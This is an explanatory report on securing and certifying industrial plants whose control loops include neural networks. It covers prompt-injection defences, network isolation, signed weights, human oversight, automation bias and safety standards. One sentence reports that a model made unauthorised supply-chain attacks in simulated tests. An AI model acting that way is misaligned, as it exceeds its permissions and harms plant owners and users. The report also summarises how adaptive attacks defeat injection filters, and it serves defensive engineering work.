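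Filters and special training help less than their first test results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers had mostly tested against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker keeps trying new inputs until one works.

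Models and defences have changed since, but a plant's owner can't base a safety argument on a filter that the next attacker may get around. It is safer to assume that hidden instructions will sometimes work and to limit what the agent's login can do. If the agent can only propose repairs, and no login can bypass the trip unless someone turns a key at the cabinet, an instruction hidden in a report may produce a strange work order but can't bypass the trip on its own.

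### Removing connections

The surest way to stop attackers on the internet is to leave them no route to the plant. NSA advises owners to make their PLCs unreachable from the internet, and this alone would have stopped the 2026 intrusions that used the manufacturer's own software. Owners first have to find the plant's internet connections, including any a vendor has set up, and then cut those nobody needs. The usual measures for the remaining connections are to require two-factor authentication and to have staff open them only while the vendor is working.

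An air gap leaves the plant with no network connection to the outside. Critics point out that Stuxnet crossed one. They also argue that air gaps rarely last, because someone eventually needs production figures in the office or lets a vendor connect a modem. Staff who don't realize the gap is gone may leave default passwords in place and monitor the internal network less closely.

An air gap is still worth having, though these are good arguments against trusting it blindly. Stuxnet was an expensive operation against a single plant, and the people who search the internet for exposed controllers can't repeat it against thousands of waterworks. An air gap is therefore a strong barrier against remote attackers, provided someone regularly checks that it is still there and staff scan whatever is carried across it on laptops and USB sticks.

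AI makes an air gap harder to maintain, because a model in a vendor's cloud needs the plant's data and vendors like to update their models often. Owners can avoid much of this difficulty by running a frozen model on a computer inside the plant, as in the reactor.

Where data must leave the plant, the owner can use a one-way link. A common type is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back, whatever software the attacker controls. NSA recommends such links for copying data out of the plant's archive. The link also blocks useful data from coming back, so a model that sets the feed rate has to be on the plant's side. A cloud model that predicts when a pump will need repair can still work, with a person reading the result and deciding what to do.

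### Zones and security levels

A plant that keeps some connections can still prevent an intruder from moving freely. Under IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, the owner divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. The links between zones are called conduits, and the owner decides what may pass through each. For the reactor, the office computers could be one zone, the neural network and its PLC a second, and the trip a third. The conduit between the second and third zones might carry the trip's status to the second zone but no commands to the trip.

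Each zone gets a target security level, which the standard defines by the attacker the zone should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
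| 4 | An attacker with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

Unlike the safety integrity levels they resemble, security levels are not based on a failure probability. They come in three kinds: the target level, the level a product is capable of, and the level the installed system achieves. A controller may be capable of level 3 but achieve a much lower level if the installer leaves the factory password in place, as happened at the Polish wind and solar farms.

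AI makes the distinction between levels 2 and 3 less clear, because much of the difference is the attacker's knowledge of control systems. If an attacker with general skills can have a model write a working script for a Siemens controller, a zone designed for level 2 faces some attacks assigned to level 3 in the standard. The definitions are still usable, but owners who chose level 2 because few people understand their equipment should reconsider.

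Zones also make intruders easier to detect because control traffic is so regular, with the same few computers talking to the same controllers all day. This regularity makes it practical to use alarms that would go off constantly in an office network. NSA suggests raising an alarm when a connection comes from a computer that engineers don't use for programming, or when someone changes a controller's program without a matching work order.

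### Signed code and weights

A digital signature lets a controller check that a file comes from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since. A controller that accepts only signed programs will reject an attacker's version even if the attacker has a valid password. Engineers can sign a neural network's weights in the same way after the final test, and the computer then checks the signature each time it loads them.

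The signature should cover everything that affects the network's behaviour, including the scaling of its inputs. An attacker who changed the pressure scale in a settings file could invalidate a proved limit without changing the weights.

A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is safe. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the engineers will sign the poisoned network. If the attacker has the signing key, as with the Stuxnet drivers, malicious files will pass the signature check. The key therefore belongs on an offline device, and it makes sense to require two people for each use.

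### Knowing what is installed

When someone reports a flaw in a piece of software, the plant's owner needs to know whether the plant uses that software. A component inventory, also called a software bill of materials, lists every program and library with its version. NSA's first hardening step is to inventory the controllers and compare each one's software with a trusted copy. For the reactor's neural network, the inventory should also include the training data, the software that trained it and any outside model it started from, because an attacker could use any of these to compromise the network.

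Inventories of software components matter more now that AI agents write and assemble software, since an agent can add a component that no person chose. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the author, human or AI, approve each new component.

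### AI-assisted bug finding

Defenders can search for weaknesses with the same models attackers use, and they have the source code. Anthropic's reports on the unproven parts of the seL4 kernel are one example. In another, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude to re-create known attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. This is only one task, described by the company that sells the model, but a speedup is plausible because language models are good at turning written attack reports into working steps. Owners should run such tests on a copy of the plant's equipment because the tests may disrupt the real controllers.

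It is not clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an NCSC official argues that attackers do, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. The difference is extreme in a plant, where a defender's agent that crashes a controller stops the defender's own production, while an attacker loses little by causing the same crash.

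Software companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that single updates from large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities, and that the developers of the Linux kernel alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. This is good news for office users, but it gives plants a backlog of patches to install.

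### Patching or recertifying

Suppose one in a hundred of those thousand monthly fixes affects a function that the reactor's control computer uses. That makes 120 relevant fixes a year. If the plant has one planned outage a year, the average fix waits six months to be installed.

Waiting to patch has become more dangerous. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixed, and the head of Frenos told Greig that AI has made it quicker to turn a published weakness into a working script. But patching quickly is also dangerous, because the earlier test results no longer count and the approval may not cover the patched program. Security specialists tend to think it negligent to leave a system unpatched, while safety engineers tend to think that about making a change without testing it.

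Whether a hurried patch is riskier than an unpatched flaw depends mostly on how exposed the equipment is. Suppose the patch has one chance in 1,000 of introducing a dangerous fault. For a gateway that faces the office network, the chance that someone exploits the flaw within six months might be one in 100, so the owner should patch at once. For a trip system with no network connection, that chance might be one in 100,000, so the patch can wait for the outage and a full test. These numbers are made up, and nobody has good data for the chance of an attack, but the estimate would have to be wrong by at least a factor of ten to reverse either decision.

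A sensible design therefore separates the parts that need approval from the parts that face outward. The parts that need approval should be small and isolated, so that they have few flaws and attackers can reach even fewer. The outward-facing parts, such as firewalls and gateways, should have no safety function, so that staff can update them within days. If a flaw is found in a controller, a firewall in front of it can often block the traffic that would exploit the flaw until the next outage. This is a stopgap, because traffic from an attacker already inside the zone doesn't pass through the firewall.

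Like the exposed parts of the system, the neural network relies on an operating system and libraries that need frequent patches, but a patch can change the behavior that was approved. For example, a new library may round numbers differently. Before each update, engineers can run a large set of recorded inputs through the old and new versions and compare the results. Small differences don't invalidate the proofs about the network if those proofs left a margin for rounding.

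### Running the plant without the network

Some attacks will succeed, and the plant then has to reach a safe state and resume operation. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the attackers destroyed the remote links, but crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The outage would have lasted longer if people could have operated the grid only through software.

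For the reactor, manual recovery starts with a switch at the control panel that disconnects the neural network and the outside links and hands the feed valve to a simple controller with a fixed set point. The operators need gauges that don't depend on the network, because they can't trust their screens after an attack like Stuxnet. Output will be lower in this mode, but the reactor should be able to run this way for weeks, since a thorough investigation can take that long.

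The plant also needs clean copies of everything it will have to reload: the PLC programs, the model weights, the settings and the signatures. The copies have to be offline, or the attacker can erase them too. Staff should practise the whole restoration on spare hardware at least once, because they tend to discover missing licence keys and forgotten passwords only when they try it.

Restoring one machine at a time and reconnecting it straight away is risky. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using another model's progress against the same target. An account left behind by one intruder could help the next attacker in the same way, so the network should stay disconnected until staff have changed every password and compared every controller with its clean copy.

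## Relying on human supervisors

Operators run the reactor by hand after an attack, and during normal operation they also watch for problems the automatic systems have missed. To count this monitoring in the risk calculation, the owner must treat the operator as a safety layer and justify the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assigned to that layer.

### When a person counts as a layer

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes a complete operator layer as one that detects, thinks and acts, so it includes the sensor, the alarm and whatever the operator uses to make the process safe. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, refuses to credit this layer if the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, acts through another layer's equipment, or has other demands on their time.

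For the reactor, the alarm needs a sensor that neither the network nor the trip uses. The operator's action could be to start a standby cooling pump, which no other layer relies on. An operator who caused the problem, for example by setting the network's limits wrongly, cannot count as protection against it. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, explain that whatever led to the mistake, such as fatigue or poor instructions, may still be present when the alarm sounds. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.)

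The operator also needs the authority to act alone. If starting the pump requires a manager's permission, calling the manager uses up time. Bridges and colleagues want extra proof for any emergency response that involves several people.

### Ten minutes to decide

Process-safety practice usually gives an operator's response a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, or one failure in ten alarms. HSE considers 0.01 the best achievable, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. An owner who claims a probability below 0.1 must also manage the whole alarm function as a safety instrumented system, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

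Suppose the reactor's cooling water slowly warms up, and an alarm sounds 40 minutes before the pressure would reach the trip's limit. Bridges and colleagues usually allow the operator no more than half of this time, here 20 minutes. They assume that deciding what to do takes 10 minutes in a complex unit and 5 in a simple one. If the operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm and 5 to start the pump and check that it works, the total is

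1 + 10 + 5 = 16 minutes

The operator's response fits within the available time, so the owner can claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for it. If the alarm sounded only 25 minutes ahead, the operator would have 12.5 minutes to respond, and the owner could claim no credit for the response unless drills showed that the staff could complete it in that time.

The operator helps only with slow events. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.5 yearly demands on the trip come from warming cooling water and the rest develop within seconds. Without the override, the operator reduces the total to 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.32 demands a year. The trip then needs a PFD of about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is still SIL 3. If all the demands developed slowly, the operator would reduce them to 0.05 a year, and SIL 2 would be enough.

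### Practice and drills

Bridges and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the PFD from working conditions. Leaving out a term that is negligible for rare tasks, it is

PFD = 0.0008 × (250 / practices per year)^0.6 × other factors

Practices include both drills and real alarms. With one practice a year and ideal conditions, the estimated probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.022. Slight fatigue doubles it, and a mostly accurate but badly laid out procedure triples it. Together they raise it to 0.13, which is too high for any credit. Four practices a year would lower it to 0.06. The multipliers are rough, but they show that a written procedure alone does not justify a PFD of 0.1.

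Drills provide more direct evidence. At three chemical companies, staff handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. In 98 drills covering 12 kinds of alarm, every operator responded correctly and in time. The average response took 2 to 7 minutes, with 10 to 30 minutes allowed.

If the drills are comparable, 98 successes support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.03 at 95% confidence. Some alarms had only five drills each, which taken alone support a PFD of at most 0.45. The operator also learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test whether anyone would have noticed it among other alarms.

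### How many alarms are too many?

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects limits from the main alarm standards. In steady operation, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, roughly the time needed to assess a problem, correct it and see the readings recover. About two in that time is sub-optimal, and more is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

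Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, likewise gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. Two of the underlying documents have newer editions, so owners should check their targets against IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and guide 191 from the equipment users' association EEMUA (2024).

A learned component can use up much of this allowance by itself. Suppose a network checks each of 500 sensors once a minute and wrongly flags one check in 10,000. It raises a false alarm every 20 minutes, or about 26,000 a year, which is half the target rate. If it also finds two real problems a year, an operator who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99.99% of the time.

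### Automation bias and skill loss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators did in the 2003 blackout. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice that deserves more trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

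Skill loss is the decline in people's ability to do a task after automation has taken it over. By the formula above, someone who does a task once a year is about 27 times as likely to get it wrong as someone who does it every working day. The formula is a planning rule and doesn't measure skill loss, so it gives only a rough idea of how much practice matters.

With the override in place, the reactor's pressure reaches the trip limit about once in ten years. If five crews share the shifts, each crew will see this about once in 50 years. As automatic protection improves, operators see fewer of these events and depend more on drills.

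Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries change their minds on a machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

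When the advice came from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because they include people who switched to the right answer.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 18% of cases and the cadets in 8%. But the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all the trials analysed.

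The cadets' training may explain their lower error rate, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

The cadets would narrowly meet a PFD limit of 0.1, although their 95% confidence interval extends to 12%, and the public would fail. Supervising a good control system is probably harder, because its advice is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. A plant's owner therefore can't assume that improving the network leaves the operator's PFD unchanged.

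### The Patriot shootdowns and the Chinese ship

In 2003, US Patriot air defence missiles hit friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that track targets and distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. People also made mistakes, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. A crew at the controls adds little protection if the normal procedure is to accept what the system recommends.

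A more recent case involved a chatbot. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that a false report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays CNN's account, based on four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were planning to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after learning that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that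 US Central Command did not immediately comment.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. According to the Jerusalem Post, an analyst at a special operations command discovered that the report was AI-generated. But Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light.

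Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible but would take more detail to confirm. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot over contrary evidence, or may have had no other evidence. It is also unclear whether a routine check caught the error or someone happened to ask the right question, in which case the next false report may get further before anyone catches it.

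### Can approval become a formality?

One argument for requiring human approval is that people may know things the AI does not. For example, an operator may know that a technician is working on the sensor that gave an odd reading. Bridges and colleagues value operators partly because operators can recognise false alarms and prevent needless shutdowns. Approval also makes a named person answerable for the decision, and that person can refuse, as people did when they stopped the operation against the Chinese ship.

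Keating objects that approvers may accept whatever the system proposes. He cites reports that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets in Gaza and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the important human decision came before any individual approval, when someone chose how much error to tolerate.

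Human approval is also a weak safeguard when the approver sees only the data the system used. Keating reports that outdated data probably led to the US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, although it is still unclear what role the military's AI targeting system played. A careful person who saw only that data could easily have approved the same target.

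An owner can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether approval has become a formality. An approver who refuses one recommendation in a thousand may be inattentive, or the recommendations may be very good.

### Testing the remedies

Planted errors can distinguish between these explanations, because the owner knows which recommendations the operator should refuse. If operators catch 29 representative planted errors in a row, this supports a PFD of 0.1 at 95% confidence. Planted errors also give operators a reason to keep looking. If one real recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and an operator reviews 20 a day, a dangerous one appears about every 16 months. If the owner plants one error in every hundred recommendations, the operator sees a planted error about every five days.

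The software must stop the planted commands from reaching the valve. The drills should also include the confusing warnings that would accompany a real fault. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left such warnings out. Even then, the results are weak evidence of how well supervisors would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Showing the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. People therefore seem to need training to use uncertainty labels. The labels also have to be accurate, because a network that assigns high confidence to wrong answers will mislead the people who take its confidence score most seriously.

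Showing sources would address a problem that Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, described to Keating. She said poor analysts have always left out where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. But a list of sources helps only if someone opens them. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

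Checking the AI against separate evidence is the most promising remedy because it can expose an error that the AI and its data share. The reactor operator could be required to read a gauge wired to its own sensor and enter the value before seeing the network's recommendation. For the ship, an equivalent check would have been to confirm the cargo from a source the chatbot had not used. Such checks take more work than clicking "approve", so it makes sense to reserve them for decisions that could cause serious harm.

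A minimum decision time prevents people from approving something the moment it appears. Bridges and colleagues cite older estimates that nuclear control room operators have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly when given 10 minutes and a 99% chance when given 40. But those operators spend the time on the diagnosis. An approver can spend an enforced wait on something else, so the wait should come with a required check.

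A minimum review time also limits how many recommendations one person can approve. An operator who spends ten minutes on each can handle at most 48 in an eight-hour shift, with no time for anything else. If the AI produces 200 in a shift, the owner needs at least five people or has to let some through without approval. When pressure rises fast, there is no time for approval, so the override and the trip still have to handle it.

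## Making the case for approval and keeping it valid

By this point the reactor's owner has a hazard analysis, reliability targets, test results, an override, some proofs and a drilled crew. Someone outside the project, such as a regulator, insurer or independent assessor, still has to agree that the plant is safe enough to run. Most of the rules they work from predate learned components, and many of the newer documents are advice or drafts.

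### Why the older standards don't fit

The older standards rely on traceability and code coverage, which reveal little about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a further difficulty for aircraft. Engineers train a network on powerful computers, then run it on a small flight computer, where it may behave slightly differently.

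The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC notes that some international standards forbid AI outright.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, was an early attempt to fit AI into functional safety. It classifies each use of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function (the usage level) and how well engineers can check it (the technology class).

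| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | A network decides when to close the trip valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide | A network checks the trip's sensor for faults |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the trip's code |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decision | A language model proposes test cases |
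| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network sets the feed rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer forecasts energy prices |

Engineers can develop and review Class I AI under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards cover part of the work and extra methods can cover the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can belong to several classes. For example, the library that does a network's arithmetic may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

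At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no route for Class III technology and allows learning only during development. At level D, it allows any class of technology and permits the AI to keep learning in service.

The reactor's network belongs at level C, because ISO/IEC's example of an indirect effect is a change in the demand rate on a safety system. The owner must therefore keep the network frozen and show that it is at least Class II. Showing this seems achievable for a small network with three inputs, since verification tools can prove limits on its output.

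Level D requires much less work, so owners will be tempted to claim it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI aid that shows operators where leaked hydrogen will spread. It assigns the aid to level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But the aid is meant to change what operators do. If wrong predictions make them act late, the shutdown system will be needed more often, so level C seems more fitting.

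### Ladkin's objection, and the successor

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes AI in a way that doesn't fit control systems. In that description, a model stores knowledge and an ordinary algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm itself plays no safety role. Ladkin contrasts this with a NASA F-15 whose neural network adjusted the flight controls in the air. The network was part of the controller, it output commands rather than predictions, and a wrong command could directly cause harm. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately cover such adaptive controllers.

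The objection is strongest for networks that learn while they run, which TR 5469 excludes from levels A1 to C. A frozen network is easier to divide into a model (the weights) and an algorithm (the code that multiplies them). Ladkin is still right that an assessor needs to know which inputs the model will receive and whether it is accurate on them. For the reactor, those inputs are every combination of temperature, pressure and flow that the vessel can reach.

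TR 5469 contains only information, not requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts may still treat it as a guide to good practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have requirements in its first part, which ISO/IEC intends for use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together.

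ISO/IEC TS 22440 is not finished. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, shows that comments on the part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026. A member of the working group was still presenting a draft in June, in Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), and the hydrogen paper listed it as a committee draft in October. An owner who needs approval now can use its ideas but can't claim to comply with it.

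### Cars, aircraft and nuclear plants

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for car makers in 2024 (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO can later replace with a full standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it fits with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a coding error, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds the requirements for the AI itself. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources for those requirements, including the range of possible inputs and any weaknesses found in operation.

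In aviation, European and American regulators started with opposite approaches. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) is writing general rules first and classifies AI by its relationship to people. At level 0 the AI does background analysis, at level 1 it assists people, at level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and no learned components in software at the two strictest DO-178C levels, A and B. EASA does not relax its requirements because a network is a small part of a larger system.

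The American FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough and recorded it in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses for cases that its rules don't cover. This is a quick way to gain experience, but regulators learn little from a network that gives optional advice on altitude about one that moves the control surfaces. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have reconciled selected learned components with conventional methods up to level C, and that standard methods are insufficient above it.

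The European rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published for comment detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and level 3, with comments due by 12 August.

ED-324/ARP6983, a joint American and European industry standard, is meant to show developers how to meet such rules. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), who are writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a supplement on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

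In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper adds no binding requirements, and existing rules continue to apply. It advises developers to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. A neural network that sorts inspection images is therefore a much more realistic first application than one that shuts down a reactor.

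### The EU AI Act

Unlike these documents, the EU AI Act is binding law. Its 2024 text classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A network that keeps a waterworks from adding too much chlorine could qualify. Chemical reactors are not on the list, although AI in their machinery might come under the Act through product safety law. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk, and Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidelines on which systems are.

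The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and security. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside body. The Act also sets no failure rate. A system could therefore satisfy the Act and still be far too unreliable for a trip function, so compliance does not replace a SIL assessment.

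These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

### What nine agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other agencies directly addresses AI in plants, but it is voluntary. Its firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The agencies cite the risk of invented information and doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

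They also want owners to ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Owners who choose AI should set thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control. Contracts should let the operator switch off a product's AI features and require the vendor to report signs that the AI can give bad advice.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. A sensible reading is that people should approve slow decisions, such as a change to the network's limits, and the override should handle fast ones. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the reactor's network, since nobody can approve a new feed rate several times a second. The agencies also warn that problems under active control can escalate before operators notice.

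### How to build a safety case

When the rules don't say what evidence is enough, the owner has to argue it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One small piece of the reactor's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the override keeps the pressure below 20 bar.
- **Argument:** it acts at 18.2 bar, after which the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second for 3 seconds, and the sensor reads at most 0.3 bar too low.
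- **Evidence:** timings of the valve and calibration records for the sensor.
- **Assumption:** the cooling works as well as it did when engineers measured the fastest pressure rise.
- **Doubt:** technicians timed the valve with the pipe empty, and it may close more slowly against flowing liquid.

The doubt is the most useful line because it gives the owner a reason to time the valve again during production. Without the argument, the timings would look like good evidence. If the valve takes a second longer to close in that test, the claim is false and the owner has to lower the threshold to 17.7 bar.

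A full case links many such pieces under one main claim, often in a diagram. The wording of the main claim matters because an assessor can't check "the reactor is safe" but can challenge "this vessel, making this product, will burst at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year".

### Six stages for a learned component

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through the part of the case that covers a learned component. Each stage produces both evidence and a piece of the argument.

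| Stage | What developers do | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role and its share of the system's safety requirements | The network must rarely push the pressure to the trip's limit |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that share into properties they can check | At 16 bar or more, never command over 3 litres per second |
| 3. Data management | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include cold starts and failing cooling pumps |
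| 4. Model learning | Train the model and justify the choices made | Explain why a small network is enough |
| 5. Verification | Check the requirements with data the trainers never saw, or by proof | Prove the feed limit for every reading |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the component and check that the assumptions hold in service | Run it with the real valve, sensors and override |

The step from stage 1 to stage 2 deserves the most scrutiny. A tool can prove that the network obeys the feed limit, but only the hazard analysis can show that a feed limit is the right protection for the vessel. If the danger comes from unreacted liquid in a cold vessel, the network can pass stage 5 and still be dangerous.

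AMLAS was made for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and reward, generating its own data as it explores. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning and demonstrates them on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. For the reactor, developers would have to justify the simulator and the reward as carefully as they would justify the training data in supervised learning.

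### The reactor's case and its weakest link

AMLAS supports only one of the four claims that the reactor's case needs.

| Claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The trip faces at most 0.1 demands a year | The proof about the feed, tests of the override | The cooling gets worse |
| The trip fails on at most 0.0017 of demands | 3,000 clean simulated demands, five valve tests a year | The simulated demands leave out a real one |
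| The relief valve fails on at most 1 demand in 100 | Bench tests and maintenance records | Deposits build up between tests |
| No single cause disables the trip and the relief valve together | Separate equipment, inspections | One crust blocks both |

The first three figures multiply to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year. The tolerable rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ for shared causes. At 0.1 demands a year, the crust must not block both protections more than about once in 330,000 demands.

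This is the weakest claim in the case, and it doesn't involve AI. If staff inspected both parts every month for ten years and never found them blocked together, the 120 inspections would support a figure of only 1 in 40 at 95% confidence, which is about 8,000 times too weak. The claim about the network is also uncertain when the plant starts up, because confirming a rate of 0.1 demands a year by counting takes 30 years without a trip. But if the true rate is 0.5 a year, the trip will act about every two years and the owner will find out, whereas nobody will notice that the crust has blocked both protections until the vessel needs them.

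How fast the crust grows is the basis for a better argument than more inspections of the same kind, which won't close the gap. If the crust needs at least six months to block either part and staff clean both every month, they would have to miss several cleanings in a row before both were blocked. The owner can check the growth rate at each cleaning. Mounting the trip's sensor directly on the vessel, with no pipe to block, would be better still.

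### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The aircraft's recent safety case should have exposed this danger.

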